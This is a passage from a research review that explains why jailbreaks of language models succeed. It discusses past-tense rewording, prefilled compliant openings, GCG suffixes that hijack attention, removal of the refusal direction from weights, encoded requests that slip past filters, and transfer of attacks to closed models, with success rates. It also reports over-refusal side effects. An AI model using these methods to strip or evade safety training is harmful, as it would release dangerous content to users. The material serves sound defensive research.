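The 2% mixture is the most informative. It cut the attack's success by 50 percentage points while raising refusals of harmless requests by only three, so the model had not simply become reluctant to answer anything. In mixtures with more refusals, general reluctance probably explains part of the improvement. A comparison model fine-tuned on the same number of present-tense refusals would have shown whether the tense of the examples mattered.

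Mismatched generalisation is much less useful for predicting *which* unfamiliar inputs will work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages, yet it did not carry over to another tense, which few people would have predicted.

A rival explanation for the past-tense results is that models treat questions about history as more innocent, which may be why rewording requests in the future tense was less effective (61% on GPT-4o). Summaries of the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 sometimes included a warning that a past-tense request might be harmful, but the model then answered because the question was historical. In those cases the safety training evidently did apply to the request, but the model wrongly classified it as acceptable to answer.

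An attack that works just as well on kinds of input that safety training covered thoroughly would be clear evidence against mismatched generalisation. Finding such an attack requires access to the safety-training data, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

The competing-objectives explanation is harder to test, because almost any successful prompt can be described afterwards as a case where helpfulness outweighed safety. The reversed rules in *Jailbroken* are the right kind of experiment, since they remove the supposed conflict but keep the rest of the prompt. If the attack had worked equally well with those rules, the result would have counted against the explanation.

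### Assigning attacks to explanations

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, sorted published attacks by the weakness they exploit. They added a third explanation, lack of robustness: small changes to a prompt get past the model's refusals because safety training included too few examples of such changes. A fourth category covers attacks that combine several weaknesses.

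Attacks that rely on a compliant opening show how uncertain these assignments are. Wei and colleagues placed prefix injection, which asks the model for such an opening, under competing objectives. Peláez-González and colleagues placed attacks that write the opening directly into the model's answer under mismatched generalisation, and GCG, which searches for a string that produces the opening, under lack of robustness. All of these attacks rely on the model continuing as it began, although they get the opening in different ways.

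The definitions also overlap, since it is hard to distinguish too few training examples (lack of robustness) from missing coverage (mismatched generalisation). The taxonomy is a reasonable way to organise attacks, but it was applied to attacks already known to work, so it doesn't test the explanations.

The success of combined attacks is especially hard to attribute to a single cause. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with prompts that combined a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model rate its own confidence. They report that the success rate rose from 14.3% for individual methods to 71.4% for the combination. In their view, safety training had covered each element but not the combinations, and the extra tasks overloaded the model's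 reasoning about safety.

The evidence for this is thin. The two percentages match success in one and five of the seven harm categories. The 14.3% is for the contrasting table alone, and the results include no test of the persona or the confidence rating by itself. The table and the confidence rating together did as well as all three elements, so the extra load from the persona made no difference.

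Shida and colleagues did not test overload separately from mismatched generalisation. They could have added a demanding but unrelated task, such as a long calculation, to see whether it also weakened refusals. Competing objectives could also explain their result. They give "for educational purposes" as an example of competing objectives, and their contrasting table presents the harmful answer as teaching material.

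A combination of attacks can also look more powerful than it is. In *Jailbroken*, the combination of prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4. If the three attacks had been tried separately and had succeeded independently at their individual rates, at least one would have worked on about 61% of requests. On Claude, the combination succeeded on 66%, well above the 48% expected from separate attempts, so the attacks may have reinforced one another on that model.

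### Patterns in successful prompts

Hughes and colleagues checked their Best-of-N results for a simpler explanation, that certain surface features, such as particular misspellings or capital letters, get requests past the model. They found no significant relation between the random changes that worked and the content of the request. They also asked models to describe lists of successful and failed prompts, and the descriptions showed no difference between the two. This second result is weak evidence on its own, because a model may be unable to identify what affects its behaviour.

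Some requests are evidently harder than others on almost any model. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings were similar for most pairs of models, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. In contrast, which scrambled version of a request succeeds seems to be largely luck. Random sampling of the answer explains only part of that luck. With the temperature at 0, the success rate after 10,000 text attempts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

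Refusals do sometimes depend on surface patterns. Claude v1.3 refused every request in the role-play jailbreaks, including a harmless one that Wei and colleagues had added as a control, so it had apparently learned to refuse the format. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that past-tense requests worked less often for harassment and adult content, probably because such requests contain more obvious warning words. They also attacked R2D2, a model trained specifically against GCG. Rewording direct requests in the past tense raised the success rate from 23% to 98%.

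### The argument that a long enough prompt can undo alignment

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, take a more general approach. They argue that if a model has any chance at all of showing a behaviour, some prompt will bring that behaviour out, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Their proof has the following premises:

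1. Every sentence has a score for the behaviour in question, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write.
2. The probability that the model gives to any text is a weighted average of two sources, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊. The source P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves better, and the weight α may be tiny but is greater than zero.
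3. The bad source stays bad. After any prompt, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.
4. The sources stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad source, each further sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a factor whose logarithm averages more than β.

When the model continues a prompt s, the rules of probability determine how much weight each source now has. The odds in favour of the bad source become

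[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

Adding a sentence typical of the bad source to the prompt raises these odds. For example, suppose a model is a mixture of a formal writer and a pirate, and the pirate's weight is one in a million. If β is 5, each sentence of pirate talk multiplies the odds by about 148. The pirate's weight is then 2% after two sentences, 77% after three and 99.8% after four.

Wolf and colleagues prove that, for any small number ε, some prompt brings the average score below γ + ε, and that its length in sentences is at most about

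(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4].

With β = 5, ε = 0.1 and α = one in a million, this comes to four sentences. If training makes the bad source another million times rarer, the number rises only to seven. Making bad behaviour rarer is therefore a poor defence on its own if the premises hold.

The proof also extends to some common safeguards. If the developer puts instructions to behave well before the user's prompt, the attacker needs a longer prompt, in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also increase the length the attacker needs. If the software draws n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the required length grows by only log(n)/β, which is less than two sentences for 1,000 answers when β is 5.

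### Do the premises hold for real models?

The proof requires more than a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. A model could have a one-in-a-million chance of being rude in each answer, whatever the prompt, so no prompt could make rudeness more likely. Such a model doesn't satisfy the proof's premises because it contains no persistently rude source that a prompt could bring out. Any model's output can be written as a mixture of some two sources, so the substantial assumption is that one of them is persistently bad and easy to tell apart from the other.

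A chat model also probably doesn't treat a user's rude text as evidence that its own next sentence should be rude. Alignment training can teach it to answer rudeness politely, and the markers in a chat separate the user's words from the model's.

Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two sources from a real model, so as a substitute they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to show an undesirable attitude. They used this copy to write prompts, which they gave to the ordinary chat version. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated after roughly three sentences, about as the theory predicted, and a standard aligning prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times larger for the chat model than for the model before alignment training, and so conjectured that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. The behaviours they tested were attitudes, such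 as hostility to immigration, and the proof covers only the next sentence. Detailed instructions for something dangerous would have to stay harmful and correct for much longer.

Results on a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggest that the change can be much slower. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a long prompt containing 100 examples of compliance, far more text than the few sentences in the calculation above. Without Best-of-N, the prompt succeeded on only 6.3% of requests. The examples may not have been typical of the "bad source" that the theory requires, but nobody can observe that source, so the theory is hard to refute.

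A limit on prompt length helps little if the premises are true. If prompts can be 1,000 sentences long and β = 5, the guarantee covers any bad source with a weight above about e^(−4,996). A model whose bad source has a smaller weight might still be unsafe, because the formula gives a sufficient length, and shorter prompts may also work.

The proof does not extend to a model with separate filters around it. A filter can reduce the chance of a particular output to zero. The text-matching filter that Deep and colleagues tested did this for exact copies of a secret. The prompts in the proof also consist of openly bad text, which an input filter should detect easily. To defeat the whole system, an attacker needs a prompt that both changes the model's behaviour and gets past the filters, and the proof does not guarantee that one exists.

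Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognise a harmful request written in it. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested the models behind two filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and found that neither could decode more than 2% of the test requests across 11 ciphers and encodings.

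However, a filter can stop messages it can't decode by blocking anything that looks encoded, though this also blocks some harmless messages. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested almost never got past Anthropic's classifier. Some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking avoids this loss by leaving the question readable and adding text optimised against the classifier.

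## What happens inside the model when an attack succeeds

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation describe how training could leave a model open to attack, but they don't identify which part of the model's computation fails. Researchers can look for that part in open-weight models by reading and altering the computation's intermediate results. Much of this work starts from the opening words of the model's answer.

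### The first few tokens of an answer

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response, which it calls shallow safety alignment. On 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

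The researchers first tested how much opening with a refusal does by itself. Llama 2's base model, which has had no alignment training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they began its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and with only "I apologize", it fell to 14.4%. A model that had learned only to open with a refusal would therefore look quite safe in an ordinary test.

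To see whether aligned models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base models on the same harmful answers. They gave both models a request and the first part of a harmful answer, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_v P_aligned(v) × log [P_aligned(v) / P_base(v)],

where v runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero if the two models predict the same thing. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a harmful answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 10%, D is about 2.2. If two models give a token 60% and 55%, D is about 0.005.

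For both Llama 2 and Gemma, D was much larger at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, then, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. The risk is clear from splitting the probability of a harmful answer into two factors:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

If safety training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 0.1% but leaves the chance of a harmful answer after that opening at 90%, the model will give harmful answers 0.09% of the time in an ordinary test, but 90% of the time when an attacker can supply the opening.

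Real models are less extreme. Llama 2's chat version produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were already written, and in 57.0% when 40 were. The 57.0% rate is not far below the base model's rate on plain requests, but the chat version still avoided harmful content in over 40% of cases.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training leads to this result. People who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its own answers, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training rarely covers what would follow a compliant opening.

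### Why a compliant opening continues

A compliant opening might switch off some safety mechanism, or the model might just continue the text as any language model would. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by starting the model's answer with "Sure, here is". On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

The opening can't have changed how the model processed the request, because it comes after the request and later tokens don't affect the computations at earlier ones. Kwon trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, and the classifier rated requests the model went on to answer as no less harmful than those the model refused.

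Kwon then blocked the early part of the answer from using information in the supplied opening. In a base model, this reduced the share of answers with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of information from elsewhere left it at 64%. Since the base model had no safety training to switch off, most of the opening's effect seems to be ordinary text continuation. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, though Kwon also found signs of a smaller effect specific to safety-trained models.

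### Training a model to recover

If shallow alignment is the problem, a model that has learned to refuse partway through a harmful answer should be harder to attack. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 "safety recovery" examples. For a model that must not explain how to make tea, an example might read "Step 1: boil the water. I cannot fulfill your request." Half of the time the refusal came first, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. To preserve the model's abilities, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers.

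| Attack and request set | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In a standard comparison of answer quality, the model's win rate against a reference model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The gains against supplied openings are the least surprising, because the training examples had the same form. GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests, so an optimised suffix may do more than produce a compliant opening. The results also don't separate the effect of recovering mid-answer from the effect of extra refusal training.

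Their fine-tuning experiments provide further evidence. Training Llama 2 on 100 harmful questions with answers raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%, and changed its predictions most at the first few tokens. When the researchers heavily penalised changes to the first five tokens, the same training raised the rate to only 4.6%.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training and made models more resistant to supplied openings.

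### The refusal direction

The model computes the opening tokens of its response over many layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which later layers modify. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as sentiment or truth, correspond roughly to directions in this space.

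In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal. They collected activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged each group, and subtracted:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests.

They did this at every layer and each token between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer. They then chose the candidate that best controlled refusals on a separate set of requests while changing other behaviour little.

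Removing the direction means subtracting the part of every activation x that lies along it. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, the new activation is

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂.

In two dimensions, if x is (3, 4) and r̂ is (1, 0), removing the part of x along r̂ gives x′ = (0, 4). The researchers did this at every layer and token. To add the direction instead, they added r to the activations at one layer.

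"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing a single direction from each model's activations sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

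An equivalent change to the weights makes the removal permanent. On 159 HarmBench requests, the success rates were:

| Model | Plain request | Direction removed | Direction and system prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety instructions. When given these instructions, the model mostly avoided harmful answers even without the refusal direction, so it must have another way to produce safe answers. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt alone doesn't explain the difference between the model families.

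The change did little damage to other abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad knowledge test and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, consistently fell by one to a few points, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

### Why intervention is stronger evidence

Arditi and colleagues calculated a direction from the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they changed the activations along this direction, the model's refusals changed, which shows that the direction affects refusal. Its ability to distinguish the two kinds of request would not have shown this. The requests also differ in topic and vocabulary, so the direction was bound to distinguish them even if the model didn't use it to decide whether to refuse.

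Their evidence that *attacks* work through this direction is weaker. On Qwen 1.8B, they added one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests. The suffix reduced the refusal direction in the activations at the end of the prompt almost to the level seen for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. But they didn't restore the direction during the attack to see whether refusals returned, and they acknowledge that one suffix on one model can't give a full explanation.

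Interventions can also mislead, because any large disturbance may break an attack. Kwon replaced the model's activation at the start of the answer with the average activation from harmful requests, and refusals returned in 100% of cases. Using the average from harmless requests also restored refusals in 100% of cases, so the first result does not prove that the attack had removed a harm signal.

A gentler intervention gave a more believable result. Adding only the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests restored refusals in 48% of cases, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. On requests not used to calculate the direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the direction over the first half of a short stretch of the answer, made up of the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens, worked as well as adding it over the whole stretch. Adding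 it over the second half, which is still early in a normal answer, did almost nothing.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Because Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones, their direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture, and they said its meaning was unclear. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harm from refusal by comparing different places in the prompt.

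Zhao and colleagues found that harmful requests had similar activations at the last token of the user's instruction, whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that open the model's turn, harmful requests that the model answered had activations more like those of harmless requests. This suggests that the model represents harm at the end of the instruction and its decision to refuse a few tokens later. In Llama 2, they measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones.

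The grouping could still reflect mistakes about harm, so the researchers designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing should lead to different answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

| Request | No intervention | Harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
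| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | Reversed: "No" | "No" |

Changing the harm direction changed the model's answer about whether the request was harmful. Adding the refusal direction pushed the model towards "No" even for the bomb request, although "No" meant that the request was harmless. The refusal direction therefore seems to make the model produce refusal words without making it treat the request as more harmful.

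Jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but some left the harm signal strong. A detector based on the harm signal identified 75% of successful persuasion attacks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Such a detector uses what the model has already computed about the request, so it can work even when the model doesn't refuse.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals at the end of the prompt for three kinds of successful attack on Llama 3.1 8B:

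| Attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, a persona prompt | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack, which disguises it as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The DAN result matches Zhao and colleagues' account. PAIR is harder to explain, because it succeeded even though the refusal signal was present. This also contradicts a summary elsewhere in *HARC* that says successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Evidently, a signal along this direction doesn't always lead to a refusal.

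Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. They conclude that the model knows what it is producing, but a more cautious reading is possible because they calculated the harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones. Such a direction should respond to harmful text whether or not the model could use that information to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that the signal is much clearer in the activation at a model-turn marker inserted partway through the answer than in the activations at the answer's own tokens.

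HARC is a training method designed to make harm and refusal signals appear together, both in the prompt and during the answer. Chua and colleagues compared it with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The average below covers PAIR, CodeAttack, persuasion and nested fiction.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | Ordinary refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
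| CodeAttack success | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Ordinary refusal training also produced most of the fall in attack success, so only the remaining difference supports the theory about coupled signals. HARC's clearer advantage is that the model refused fewer harmless requests. HARC's weak effect on CodeAttack fits the theory, since that attack left little of either signal to strengthen. On the 70-billion-parameter version, however, HARC cut CodeAttack's success from 68.8% to 24.2%. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed against HARC.

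### Refusal features in successful and failed attacks

A direction obtained by averaging many requests may combine several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to split activations into simpler parts. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

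In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started with features that pointed roughly along the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on refusals. They classed features that appeared for all seven types of harmful request as refusal features, and the rest as harm features.

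To study attacks, they took harmful requests disguised as innocent ones, both successful and failed, and had GPT-4o rewrite them in openly harmful form. They kept the pairs in which the model refused the open version, and measured how much lower each feature's activity was in the disguised version:

relative fall = (activity in open version − activity in disguised version) / activity in open version.

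| Model and features | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, refusal features | 73% | 18% |
| Gemma, harm features | 49% | 30% |
| Llama, refusal features | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, harm features | 10% | 5% |

Disguising a request could have lowered these features whether or not the attack worked, so successful attacks need to be compared with failed ones. Refusal features fell about four times as much in successful attacks as in failed ones, on both models. Harm features fell little on Llama, which fits the idea that the model can detect harm and still comply. On Gemma, successful attacks weakened both kinds of features.

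These falls are correlations, since Yeo and colleagues did not restore the features during an attack. They did suppress the harm features, which reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama. Suppressing a much larger set of random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. So recognising harm normally contributes to refusing, even though the two are separate.

The study is not fully independent of the earlier work, because its search started from the refusal direction. It would probably have missed a mechanism that acts along a different direction.

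### How an optimised suffix takes over the end of the prompt

Information moves between tokens through a component called attention, which lets each token draw on the ones before it. Arditi and colleagues had noticed that, under their one suffix, the attention components that contribute most to the refusal direction shifted from the harmful instruction to the suffix. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied this at a much larger scale. They used GCG to build 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each for one harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests and the best on 20% to 60%. (Yeo and colleagues had found GCG ineffective on Gemma 2 2B and used other suffixes.)

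The researchers first found the route through which a suffix takes effect. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the chat markers just before the answer in 1,000 successful attacks, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking other routes had much less effect. Even when the researchers supplied a compliant opening themselves, blocking the same route still stopped more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes, so this route does more than make the model begin with "Sure". That may be why training Llama 2 to recover from bad openings didn't fully protect it against GCG.

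Next they ran the experiment in reverse, replacing the attention output at the chat markers in failed attacks with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The attack needs this route, as blocking it showed, and the attention output copied there is usually enough to make the attack succeed.

They also measured how strongly each part of the prompt affects the last position before the answer. If Y is the total attention output there and Y_T is the contribution from a group of tokens T, then

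dominance of T = (Y_T · Y) / (Y · Y).

The tokens' dominance scores add up to 1. For example, if Y is (4, 0) and the suffix contributes (3, 1), the suffix's dominance is 12/16, or 0.75. GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including hand-written jailbreaks, and the harmful instruction had correspondingly little.

Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes. The pattern also held among attacks that the model refused, so strong dominance isn't just a by-product of success.

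If dominance helps a suffix work, raising it should produce better suffixes and lowering it should weaken existing ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested both predictions. They added a term to GCG's objective that favours attention from the suffix to the chat markers, and measured the average share of requests on which the resulting suffixes worked. Separately, they weakened the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the chat markers, without using information about where the suffix was.

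| Model | Requests broken: ordinary GCG | Requests broken: dominance encouraged | Attack success before weakening | Attack success after weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Weakening the links lowered scores on two tests of ordinary ability by at most 2.2 percentage points. The results support the mechanism in both directions, although the gain on Qwen from encouraging dominance was small. The method has not been tested as a defence against attackers who adapt to it, and they might find suffixes that spread their influence over more links.

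### One direction or many?

Refusal may involve more than one direction, contrary to the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, tasks the model can't do and questions with missing information. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated.

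Adding any of these directions nevertheless made the model refuse more and more requests, including harmless ones, and only the style of refusal differed. For instance, a direction based on incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion.

Removing one of the separate directions, however, usually eliminated few refusals on a mixed set of requests, and never more than 14.1% on Gemma. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 81.1% of refusals on Gemma, 87.1% on Qwen and 69.5% on Llama 3.

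This qualifies the original claim without overturning it. The mixed direction is still a single direction, and removing it eliminates most refusals. But a direction calculated from one narrow set of requests may miss much of what the model uses to refuse, so a removal test can fail because the researchers chose too narrow a set of examples.

According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that refusal depends on "concept cones", families of directions that can each control it. If several directions can control refusal, finding one of them doesn't show that the model normally uses it. Joad and colleagues also mention "hydra" features, which stay inactive until someone suppresses the features that normally cause a refusal. With such backups, removing one component may have little effect even if the model usually relies on it.

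The mechanisms also differ between attacks. A supplied opening doesn't change the model's representation of the request, a GCG suffix takes over the positions just before the answer, and disguising the request in code may prevent the harm signal from forming. A defence built on one of these findings can fail against the other attacks. For example, a supplied opening can't affect Kwon's classifier, which reads only the prompt, but attacks that change the prompt can weaken it.

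### Larger models and reasoning models

Most of the detailed experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because recording and altering activations takes a lot of computing power. Arditi and colleagues, however, tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, and in 2026 Chua and colleagues used their method to choose layers for HARC on 70- and 72-billion-parameter models without retuning it. Kwon found that a supplied opening cut refusals on a 14-billion-parameter model from 100% to 15%, while the internal harm signal remained strong. None of these studies covers the leading closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see.

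Researchers still use the refusal direction on newer models, but they have to check it each time. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) calculated the direction for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and repeated the addition and removal tests before using it to study multiple-choice questions.

Reasoning models complicate the account, because they write out a chain of thought before the answer. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to reverse refusals in a reasoning version of Llama 8B by changing its activations:

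| Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|
| Kept as originally written | 39% |
| Removed | 70% |
| Written again with the activations changed | 94% |

When the researchers kept the rewritten chain of thought but stopped changing the activations, 48% of the effect remained. The text the model has already written therefore helps determine whether it refuses, much as a compliant opening does in an ordinary chat model. An attack that changes the reasoning could work even if the refusal direction is intact at the end of the prompt.

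At least one reasoning model also seems to represent harm separately from refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) used a classification task on s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned to reason. Weakening the model's compliance direction made it answer "I cannot assist", while weakening its perceived-harm direction made it classify the content as safe.

### Testing a proposed mechanism

The following procedure combines the strongest parts of these experiments:

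1. **Predict.** Before running the test, write down which signal the attack should change, at which layers and tokens, and in which direction. Include a result that would count against the idea. If an attack supposedly works by suppressing refusal features, for example, those features should fall much less when it fails.
2. **Measure matched prompts.** Compare the same request in plain form, with the attack, and with random text of the same length.
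3. **Intervene in both directions.** Restore the signal during successful attacks and count the refusals, then suppress it on plain requests and count the harmful answers.
4. **Run controls.** Repeat the intervention with random directions of the same size and with activations from harmless requests. A base model can show whether the effect depends on safety training at all.
5. **Use unseen attacks.** Fix every setting, then test new requests, new examples of the same attack and at least one different family. If the mechanism appears only in GCG suffixes, the claim should be limited to GCG suffixes.
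6. **Check for damage.** Test ordinary abilities and harmless requests, and read some of the answers. An intervention that makes the model incoherent will also stop refusals, and one that makes it refuse everything will stop attacks.

The results of steps 3 and 4 also give a rough estimate of how much of an attack the mechanism explains:

share explained = (refusals with signal restored − refusals with random control) / (refusals without attack − refusals under attack).

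In Kwon's main experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the harm direction accounts for (48 − 14) / (100 − 3), or about 35%, of the refusals that the compliant opening removed. The rest may involve other directions, or Kwon may have added the harm direction at the wrong strength or in the wrong layer.

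## Why attacks work on some models and not others

Most of the experiments on activations explain an attack on one model at a time, but a prompt that succeeds on one model may fail on another. An attack *transfers* if a prompt built on one model, the source, also succeeds on a second model, the target. Transfer matters to attackers because they can search for prompts on an open-weight model and then send them to a closed one.

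### From Vicuna to ChatGPT

The best-known transfer results come from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the 2023 paper that introduced GCG. The researchers built suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, on two sizes of Guanaco as well, another open model. They added the suffixes to 388 new harmful requests and sent the combined prompts to closed models.

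| Target | Plain request | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column allows up to four attempts per request. For PaLM 2 it allows up to 32, because the researchers checked eight answers to each prompt.

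"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" suggests that the attacks transferred best from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, which made Vicuna a partial copy of ChatGPT. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its copies. Claude's rates may also have been low because its chat interface seemed to screen messages before the model saw them.

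Transfer improved during the first half of the 500-step search and then declined, probably because the search began fitting the suffix to peculiarities of the source models. *AnchorRep* (2026) similarly found that less thoroughly optimised suffixes worked more often when moved from one request to another.

### Transfer to newer models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, rebuilt suffixes from the same source models and tested them on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. The suffixes did not increase the success rate on average on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, all trained on human or AI preferences. Suffixes built on one size of Llama 2 did not work reliably even on the other size.

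The suffixes transferred poorly partly because the search itself was weak. Suffixes built directly on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 percentage points, and a suffix that fails on the model it was built on is weak evidence about transfer. Meade and colleagues therefore claim only that GCG seldom finds transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

Hofer and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only injections that had worked on the source model, Qwen3-4B. About 25% to 36% of these also worked on other Qwen models, but under 2% worked on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports transfer at least as strong as in 2023, but it follows the 2023 test procedure, including the choice of target models, so the two findings are compatible.

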